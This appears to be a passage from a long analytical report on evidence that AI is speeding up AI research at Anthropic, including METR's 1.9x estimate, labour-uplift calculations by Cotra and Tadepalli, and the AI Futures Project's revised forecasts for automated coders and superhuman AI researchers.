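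| Date | One jump, old pace | Steady pace of 1.87 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 15 | 11.2 |
| October 2026 | 21 | 22.5 |
| April 2027 | 27 | 33.7 |

By October 2026 the two columns are only 1.5 points apart, a difference that noise could easily hide. The difference is easier to see in how fast scores rise after the jump, with the first lab gaining 6 points from April to October and the second gaining 11.2.

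The unreleased models matter because a lab's internal models are ahead of its public ones, so they add observations after Mythos, where the two explanations predict different scores. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single step at Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models rule this out. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x, which Anthropic had published in the system card for a Haiku model, to 1.9x.

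According to Lorica, METR's researchers are also confident that the sceptics' explanation, faster growth in training compute, doesn't account for the acceleration as a whole. They had internal figures on training runs, which the people arguing in the spring did not. A large training run may still explain part of the jump at Mythos, but it can't easily explain why later models kept improving quickly.

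In *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News summarised METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, on which AI has long improved faster than on work that is hard to check.

### Working back to labour uplift

METR's estimate of the pace concerns the last of the five steps between capability and progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses that estimate to work backwards through the earlier steps, starting from an overall pace of 2x. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

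If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole acceleration. With s as software's usual share of progress,

software pace = 1 + (overall pace − 1) / s.

Software must improve 2.5 times as fast as before if s is two-thirds, and 3 times as fast if s is one-half. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about how large the speedup was and how much of it AI caused.

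To estimate labour uplift from the software speedup, Cotra assumes that researchers and experiment compute matter about equally, so that research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If experiment compute also stayed on its old trend, labour uplift must be the square of the software speedup, or between 4x and 9x. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

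The answer depends heavily on the inputs. This table gives the labour uplift needed at the centre of METR's range and at the two ends of its statistical interval, with software supplying two-thirds of progress and different exponents on labour:

| Overall pace | Software pace | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.75x | 2.2x | 3.1x | 6.5x |
| 2x | 2.5x | 3.7x | 6.3x | 21x |
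| 2.8x | 3.7x | 6.5x | 14x | 78x |

If researchers and chips are poor substitutes for each other, the calculation may have no answer. With an elasticity of 0.5 and Greenblatt's weights, research effort can't rise above about 2.2x without more experiment compute, however fast people work, so a software pace of 2.5x would be impossible. AI that chooses better experiments could help in the same way as extra chips. With Greenblatt's exponents and software supplying two-thirds of progress, doubling the overall pace takes a labour uplift of 5.3x, or 3x if research taste has also doubled.

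Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10x, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI contributed much, hiring and growing compute made up for the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. At the new pace, that difficulty grows faster, while Anthropic's human workforce grows about as fast as before. AI therefore has to provide more and more uplift to keep the pace at 2x.

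The labour uplift needed for a given acceleration depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues use growth rates in which software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which implies that each improvement raises the effort needed for the next in the same proportion. At those rates, if software starts improving 2.5 times as fast, the labour uplift needed is 6.3x at first, about 11x after two months and about 32x after six. Cotra's 10x therefore fits an AI-driven acceleration that is only a couple of months old, or one in which ideas get harder to find more slowly than these figures imply. Cotra calls the 10x very uncertain and thinks substantially higher or lower figures are plausible.

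### The staff's own estimate

Cotra says the 10x figure "lines up surprisingly well" with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12x. The median answer in the March poll had been about 4x.

The agreement between the two figures provides some confirmation, because one comes from benchmark scores and the other from people's impressions. If staff had reported an uplift of 1.5x, Greenblatt's formulas would have given an overall pace of less than 1.2x, and it would have been hard to believe that AI had nearly doubled the pace. But the confirmation is weak, because almost any large reported uplift would have been consistent with the calculation. With the inputs in the table above, it could have agreed with staff reports of 4x or 20x.

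The staff's answers are also unlikely to be accurate, because people misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) distrusted Anthropic's February survey for the same reason. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their speed by a factor of about 1.5, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, their 12x becomes 8x. In the spring, the staff reported 4x and Greenblatt guessed 1.55x. If they are now overestimating by the factor his guess implies, their 12x becomes between 4x and 5x. Some may also be reporting their uplift on new tasks, which is higher than their uplift in value.

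After these corrections, the staff's reports are still compatible with METR's estimate, though the close match between 10 and 12 is gone. If software supplies two-thirds of progress, an uplift of 4.6x gives an overall pace of about 1.9x, and 8x gives 2.4x, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Cotra's calculation uses METR's judgement of how much of the acceleration AI caused, which METR made after interviewing staff and reading employee surveys. If what the staff said helped persuade METR that AI was the cause, their reports affected both sides of the comparison. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews influenced METR.

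### Did experiment compute do part of the work?

The 80% may also partly reflect the effect of more chips rather than of AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but labs also need chips to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more chips as AI made its researchers more productive.

The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have more ideas and finished code than their chips can test, so an additional chip is worth more than before. If chips cost the same as before, the lab should add them until it restores the old ratio of labour to compute, with K times as much of both. Research effort then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. On a logarithmic scale, AI supplies 55% of this increase and compute supplies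 45%.

Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, which leaves 44% for AI itself and 36% for experiment compute. The remaining 20% is still unexplained. Some staff METR interviewed described this situation. One said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives Tadepalli's answers to several objections. The most serious is that chips don't have a constant price. Anthropic has to buy more in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers, so it would have added fewer than the simple model implies. Tadepalli accepts this, but calculates that AI's share would rise from 55% to 80% only if each doubling of experiment compute made the next chip about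 2.5 times as expensive. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, AI's share would stay below 75% even if each doubling quadrupled the cost of the next chip.

Another objection is that Anthropic may have been slow to reallocate its compute. For AI's contribution to reach 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the optimal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, since allocating compute is among a frontier lab's most important decisions. A third objection is that labour may matter much more than compute. But Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on staff than on compute for R&D, which suggests that labour's exponent is, if anything, below 0.55.

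The argument has no data on experiment compute at Anthropic and relies instead on what a sensible company would have done. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, so it could afford more chips. But that growth rate isn't new, and an acceleration requires experiment compute to have grown faster than it did before October 2025. In September Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute. A series of such snapshots going back to 2024, along with total compute, would largely settle whether experiment compute has grown faster.

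Until then, the labour uplift provides a rough check. Here is the uplift needed to keep software improving 2.5 times as fast, using Cotra's equal exponents and the same assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find:

| Time at the faster pace | Experiment compute on its old trend | Experiment compute scaled with uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.3x | 2.5x |
| 2 months | 11x | 3.3x |
| 6 months | 32x | 5.7x |
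| 12 months | 169x | 13x |

Staff reports of about 12x fit either a two-month-old acceleration in which AI did all the work or a year-old one in which experiment compute grew along with uplift. If AI began to drive the acceleration around the time of Mythos Preview, about six months had passed by October. The first column then requires an uplift that nobody at Anthropic reports, while the second requires 5.7x, which is within the range of the corrected staff estimates. This only moderately favours Tadepalli. If ideas get harder to find more slowly than assumed here, the figures in both columns shrink and the first column becomes plausible again.

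METR and Tadepalli may also agree on the facts but disagree about how to assign credit. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and Anthropic responds by raising experiment compute to 2.5 times its trend level, software improves 2.5 times as fast. With AI alone it would have improved 1.66 times as fast, and with the extra compute alone, 1.51 times. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it useful, there would have been no acceleration without AI, and METR could fairly credit AI with the whole speedup. Tadepalli considers this the charitable reading of the 80%.

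METR's way of counting is appropriate for asking whether AI set off the acceleration, but the separate contribution of chips matters more to a government considering a limit on compute. Tadepalli concludes that the case for restricting R&D compute is stronger than METR's figure suggests. The choice of method also affects how to interpret METR's finding that Anthropic faces no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. On Tadepalli's account, there is no shortage because Anthropic can keep adding chips, which costs money and has limits that better software alone does not.

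### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic gave its own estimate three months before METR's, writing in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this assessment because models were scoring so high on its most concrete tests that further improvement would not show.

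METR could compare this with a private version of the same report. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

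The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how close that guess was to 2. No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's interval for the AECI is more than forty times as wide as that difference.

The factor matters because a doubling caused by AI is the warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, under the version in force since July, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed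 the threshold by then.

Cotra goes further and interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. That follows if the threshold requires progress to have doubled mainly because of AI, but not if AI has to double the pace by itself. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x, it alone raises the pace to about 1.7x, the same figure that Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's estimates. With Tadepalli's 44%, the figure is about 1.4x. Anthropic told investors in its early November filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

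## The AI Futures Model and its revised forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. The group had centred a scenario on the same year in April 2025. It changed its forecasts to later dates that December, then to earlier ones during 2026. It publishes its models and reasons, so outsiders can see which evidence changed the forecasts and by how much.

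### A scenario and two methods

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding and then builds superintelligence within 2027. Most of the team expected this to take longer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, though he still considered 2027 the most likely year. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

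The forecast that accompanied the scenario was for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat harder to reach. The forecasters used two methods. In the first, they extrapolated METR's time horizons by choosing how long a task a superhuman coder would have to complete, then counting how many times the time horizon would have to double to reach that length. In the second, they estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, then added time for each gap between the benchmark and an engineer's real job, such as handling large codebases, working without a score to check progress against, and running several projects at once. The second method is partly bottom-up, but the forecasters had to guess how long each gap would take to close.

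In many of the simulations, time horizons grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that this curve reaches an infinite time horizon within a few years almost regardless of the data. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the second 4.5, the third 4.05 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. An AI that starts with a one-second horizon would reach 1,000-hour tasks only about a year after one that starts with a one-hour horizon. With a constant five-month doubling time, the gap would be about five years.

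This is a serious flaw in a method meant to extrapolate from measurements, because the assumed shape of the curve largely determines the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to fix several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. The model's median forecast was December 2028, but Lifland had already set his own at 2030 to allow for undiscovered errors.

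### The three stages of the December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model replaced this forecast with a simulation of a lab's research, in three stages.

In the first stage, which ends with the Automated Coder, AI automates coding. At each step, the model calculates the effective compute of the lab's best AI, the share of coding that this AI can do, and the research that the lab produces with its coding labour and experiment compute. This research improves the lab's software, which raises effective compute for the next step. Coding tasks substitute poorly for each other in the model, with an elasticity of about a third, so the tasks left to people limit the gains from automating the others. The automated share follows an S-curve whose ceiling is 105% by default, because a curve with a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some coding to people.

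The second stage automates research taste. Unlimited code would help a lab only up to a point, and the authors were very unsure where that point is. Their 90% interval for the research speedup from infinite coding labour runs from 2x to 201x. The model therefore compares AI's taste with the range among human researchers. Lifland originally estimated that a top researcher's taste was worth 3.7 times a median researcher's. An AI that matches the best people at both research taste and coding is a Superhuman AI Researcher.

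In the third stage, the intelligence explosion, AI's taste keeps improving beyond the human range. The next milestones are a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence. The speed of this stage depends heavily on how much AI's taste improves with each doubling of effective compute.

The new model's forecast for full coding automation is about three to five years later than the old one's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. If five years of work remain at the human pace, for example, the wait is two and a half years if AI doubles the average pace along the way, but more than four if AI raises it by only 20%.

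### Kwa's simpler model

The full model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, who had found it very complex, published an alternative with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It took about 15 hours to build and write up. It has two equations, one for how fast software improves and one for how much research AI can do:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

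f / (1 − f) = (C × S / H)^v

| Term | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | How efficient the software is, as a multiple of its starting level | Grows 5x a year at first |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| f | Automated share | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026 |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| α and ζ | How much extra labour and extra compute add | Sum of 0.8 to 1, with labour's part 12% to 35% of it |
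| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| H | Effective compute at which AI can automate half of research | Follows from the other inputs |
| v | How quickly automation rises with effective compute | 0.24 to 0.67 |

The left side of the first equation is the speed at which software improves. The first term on the right applies Amdahl's law, so when AI does half of the research, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The second term is the contribution of compute. The third covers both the gains from building on better software and the growing difficulty of improving it. With β at 0.65, the middle of the range, the lab needs 1.57 times as much research effort after each doubling of S to keep software improving at the same percentage rate.

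The second equation is METR's S-curve for the automated share, rearranged to give the odds that AI can do a given piece of research. If v is 0.35, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a share of 50% to 69%.

At the model's middle values, research effort grows about 2.4-fold in the first year, with more researchers contributing 1.16x, more compute 1.93x and more automation only 1.09x. This is not quite enough to offset the growing difficulty, so software growth slows from 5x a year to a little over 4x. Raising the automated share from 37.5% to 99% overnight would increase research effort by only about 2.4x, because labour counts for much less in this model than in Greenblatt's formula.

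The median date for 99% automation is 2032, even though Kwa chose three assumptions to be conservative: AI never automates everything, finished tasks can't make up for missing ones, and growth never becomes superexponential. The model also doesn't treat research taste separately, so it can't predict how fast research would go once AI surpassed human researchers. Most simulations still produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. In this model, the date falls after 2036 only if automation is slow and returns diminish steeply.

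That result shows that a forecast for the early 2030s doesn't depend on the most speculative parts of the larger model. But METR took many of the simpler model's inputs from other forecasting models, so its agreement with the larger model is partly built in. Kwa wanted to test the simpler model on earlier years, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that there is almost no data to test it on.

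### One parameter and twenty-one years

Kwa's main complaint about the AI Futures Model concerned one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success. Kokotajlo initially thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three working years, almost 14 doublings away. If every doubling takes 5.5 months, his early estimate for the first one, AI reaches that horizon in late 2031. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches it in early 2029, and if each takes 10% more, in early 2038. METR's data can't reliably distinguish between these curves.

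Kwa suspected that rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range much more than time horizons do. But nobody has measured uplift precisely either. METR's trial with 47 new developers gave an estimate of 1.04x, which METR considers too low, while Anthropic staff polled in the spring reported about 4x. The AI Futures Project tested Kwa's suggestion in August, after one more update based mainly on time horizons.

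### Faster horizons in the first quarter

Three months after the model's launch, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also moved their medians for TED-AI earlier by about a year and a half.

Most of the reasons for the revisions concerned METR's time horizons. METR had released its new task suite, and recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

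The second change was a judgement about what the job requires, which cannot be derived from a trend line. It had a smaller effect than the first. If we start again from GPT-5's 25-minute time horizon and assume a constant doubling time, the faster trend brings the date forward by about 21 months and the lower requirement by about 6 months.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the group's *AI 2027* scenario with actual events and found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. But these averages combine different kinds of measures, including benchmark scores, data centre construction and company revenue. The measure closest to automated research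 is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the group's estimate of that speedup was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. Part of that shortfall arose because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

### Uplift and revenue in August

By August the group agreed with much of Kwa's complaint. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that no one knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They kept time horizons as one input, but gave more weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

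In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1x means that AI provides no help at all. The wait is

months to Automated Coder = D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2x, 20x and 5 months, which makes the wait about 21 months and the date roughly May 2028.

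The doubling time was based largely on the coding uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, which rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. Adjusting for the fact that Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's usual trend lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened it again out of respect for the views of colleagues who thought progress was slower.

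The table gives the forecast date, counting from mid-August 2026, for the low and high estimates of uplift as well as Kokotajlo's:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 4x | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2027 |

Uplift is poorly measured, but this uncertainty moves the date by three years rather than 21. Only about four doublings remain from Kokotajlo's starting point, compared with 14 in the time-horizon calculation, so the shape of the curve affects the date less. Making each doubling 10% longer than the last would add only four months. Kwa seems to have been right on this point, as long as the people reporting uplift aren't exaggerating more each time.

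The group's third method used the revenue of the leading AI developer, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The group extended this relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to check than uplift because companies publish it, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

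Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose each method's inputs and already had a view about the answer. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been subconsciously biased, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Their co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model's results were overconfident, and he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

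The August version also simulates the lab's main training run, so better methods don't help until the lab has trained a model with them. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Overall, the forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

### A 1.7x speedup

Less than three months later, in November, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The model failed this unplanned test, since even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then.

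Under Greenblatt's exponents, if software supplies two-thirds of progress, a 1.7x overall pace requires a labour uplift of about 3.7x. That pace was also ahead of the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, OpenBrain first uses AI to do a week and a half of algorithmic research in a week, which speeds up overall progress by less than 1.5x because algorithms are only part of it. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the group retraced the scenario's path with its model and found that the overall speedup would reach 1.7x around April 2027. Real progress therefore appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, where it had previously lagged the most.

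凤凰网 notes that public evidence is much stronger for the 1.9x rise in Anthropic's benchmark trend than for AI's share of that rise, which the 1.7x estimate depends on. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that AI has sped progress up by at least 1.7x, and considers METR's findings five times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The forecaster should raise the chance to about 17%. Reaching 50% would require findings 24 times as likely. Anyone who adopts 1.7x must either consider METR's evidence very strong or no longer trust the model that gave 4%.

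The authors didn't rely on that model alone. They added several simple extrapolations, which give these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's graph of automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
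| A small model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method has two dates, the later of which allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The fourth method assumes that each ECI point adds more to research speed than the last, and that this effect keeps growing at a steady rate. It gives December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI had sped up research very little until a year ago. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

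The February date is the least convincing. To get it, the authors ran the existing model many times, discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate, and looked at when the rest produced a Superhuman AI Researcher. This selects for unusual runs. In the typical remaining run, AI had already matched a median researcher's taste by September, and automation goes on to speed up progress further. If the model missed the speedup because of a flaw in its structure, its fastest runs may be wrong about the following months too. The authors found that the forecast moved later when they also required a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, since most of the fast runs had climbed to 1.7x more steeply than that.

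All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

### Why did the model miss?

Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's parameters and structure to see what would have predicted the speedup, but they reached no firm conclusion. They infer that AI's contribution to research must recently have grown by a larger factor with each ECI point. So the model could have been roughly right about how capable AI would be by November but underestimated how much that capability would help.

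The August update already listed some possible causes. Its projections of compute and staff dated from the previous December, and Halstead had since begun to expect more investment. The projections also gave little weight to rumours that labs could gain unusually fast in 2026 by scaling up pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. The model did not use research taste to predict when AI would automate coding, although Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts in early results from one test. An AI that chooses better experiments could speed up a lab even if its effect on coding were as expected.

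Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also leaves the cause open, suggesting it could be stronger coding uplift or better performance at research itself. Either way, he thinks the case for shorter timelines is clear, because if METR is right, AI is both closer to full automation than he thought and approaching it faster.

The group has begun to use the model to judge policies. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five. Continuing Anthropic's own 14-day trial of the idea throughout takeoff would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Postponing a large training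 run by six weeks, which Anthropic has also done, adds a delay of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and the model's November forecast had just failed.

### Have forecasters overreacted?

Tadepalli (2026) thinks so in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings and calculated that a 7x labour uplift would be enough to explain the acceleration. He then worked out what else would be true if researchers were seven times as fast.

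With Greenblatt's exponents, a lab could lose a fraction x of its experiment compute and break even if

(1 − x)^0.45 × 7^0.55 = 1,

which makes x about 91%. By a similar calculation, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree with either statement. The staff reports of 12x came from informal polls in which people clicked an emoji on Slack, and he suspects that far fewer would have claimed to be 1,100% more productive.

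OpenAI did ask its researchers about trade-offs of this kind. At the median, they said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The same formula converts those answers into a labour uplift of about 1.3x, which speeds up overall progress by only 10–12%.

This question is better than the one in the Slack polls because respondents have to compare AI with something they value. But it measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025, and omits what that model already contributed. If GPT-5.2 had made researchers 1.3 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 1.7x and the overall pace about 1.2x. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is higher than the survey implies, but not by much. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less from AI than Anthropic's do.

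If AI explains so little, Tadepalli's main candidate for the rest is experiment compute. Doubling it relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by 1.24x with no change in labour uplift. He also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with its rivals' public models in the autumn even though its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI help already decided who led the field, a lab with less of it should have fallen further behind. He admits that DeepMind may still lag on internal models. It could also have caught up by spending more.

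The disagreement about dates is smaller than the titles of these posts suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks these people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving.

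Tadepalli's larger disagreement with the group is about what happens after AI automates research. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a later milestone that better research will lead to. People with longer timelines often expect other obstacles, such as collecting data in fields far from AI research. METR's evidence comes from inside one lab and has no bearing on whether they are right.

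## Which disagreements decide whether an intelligence explosion follows

Someone who expects AI to automate research in 2035 can be more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow than someone who expects automation in 2027. Time horizons and task lists help estimate when automation will happen, but they are much less useful for predicting whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. That depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much computing power it takes to test them, and how much each improvement in software adds to the AI workforce.

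### When progress feeds on itself

Imagine a lab where AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. Let S be the level of its software, meaning what those chips can achieve. Forecasters often write the speed at which S rises, S′, as

S′ = labour^a × S^(1 − b).

The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps, since doubling the labour multiplies the speed by 2^a. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (In Greenblatt's formula, b was the weight on compute instead.) If b were zero, a constant workforce would improve the software by the same percentage every year. The higher b is, the faster that percentage falls.

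Better software also enlarges the AI workforce. If AI labour grows as S^k, substituting this into the formula and dividing by S gives the growth rate:

S′ / S = S^(a × k − b).

The growth rate rises with S only if a × k is greater than b. Otherwise, each improvement adds too little labour to offset the greater difficulty of the next one.

If k = 1, software twice as good lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. In that case, with a = 0.35 and b = 0.3, each doubling of S takes about 3% less time than the last and progress speeds up, but with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, each doubling takes 32% longer and progress slows. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, a lab in the second case needs three and a half years for five doublings, after which its software improves at a quarter of the original rate.

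Even the accelerating lab would need about ten years and 66 doublings to reach ten times its original pace, and it would probably hit physical limits long before that. Chan and colleagues find much faster acceleration using published estimates that average a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. With those values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and the pace rises tenfold in about a year and a half. So it matters how far a × k exceeds b, as well as whether it does.

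The simpler model that Thomas Kwa published in February shows that the two questions are separate. Its formula for software progress has the same form, where a is at most 0.35 and b is at least 0.3. AI labour grows with an exponent k of at most 0.67 as automation nears completion, so a × k can't exceed about 0.23, which is less than b. Progress in this model therefore can't sustain its own acceleration, but the median date for 99% automation is still 2032 because compute keeps growing.

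The way labs trade off researchers against chips is evidence about a, past improvements are evidence about b, and the cost and quality of AI researchers are evidence about k. Forecasters usually estimate a and b together. When software improves at a steady percentage rate, growth in research labour must offset the growing difficulty, so a times the growth rate of labour equals b times the growth rate of software. The ratio a / b is therefore the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research labour, which economists call the returns to research. With k at 1, an explosion requires returns above 1.

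### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate of the returns with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill:

| Estimate | Field | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
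| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the last range is entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly in the years these estimates cover, so some of the apparent gains from research may have come from larger training runs. The average a of 1.40 makes this more likely, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour by counting people who had published papers in each field, which can miss contributors from neighbouring fields. But most estimates cover only pretraining and leave out gains from later training and better tools, so the true returns could also be higher.

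Nobody agrees on how fast software is improving, either. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which makes the returns exactly 1. But the studies they review put software growth anywhere from 1.5x a year, for pretraining at small scale, to 10x, for the whole process of building a model. The table below keeps research inputs growing threefold and applies their condition for self-sustaining acceleration at each rate:

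| Software growth per year | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.37 | 52% |
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 20% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 17% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 8% |

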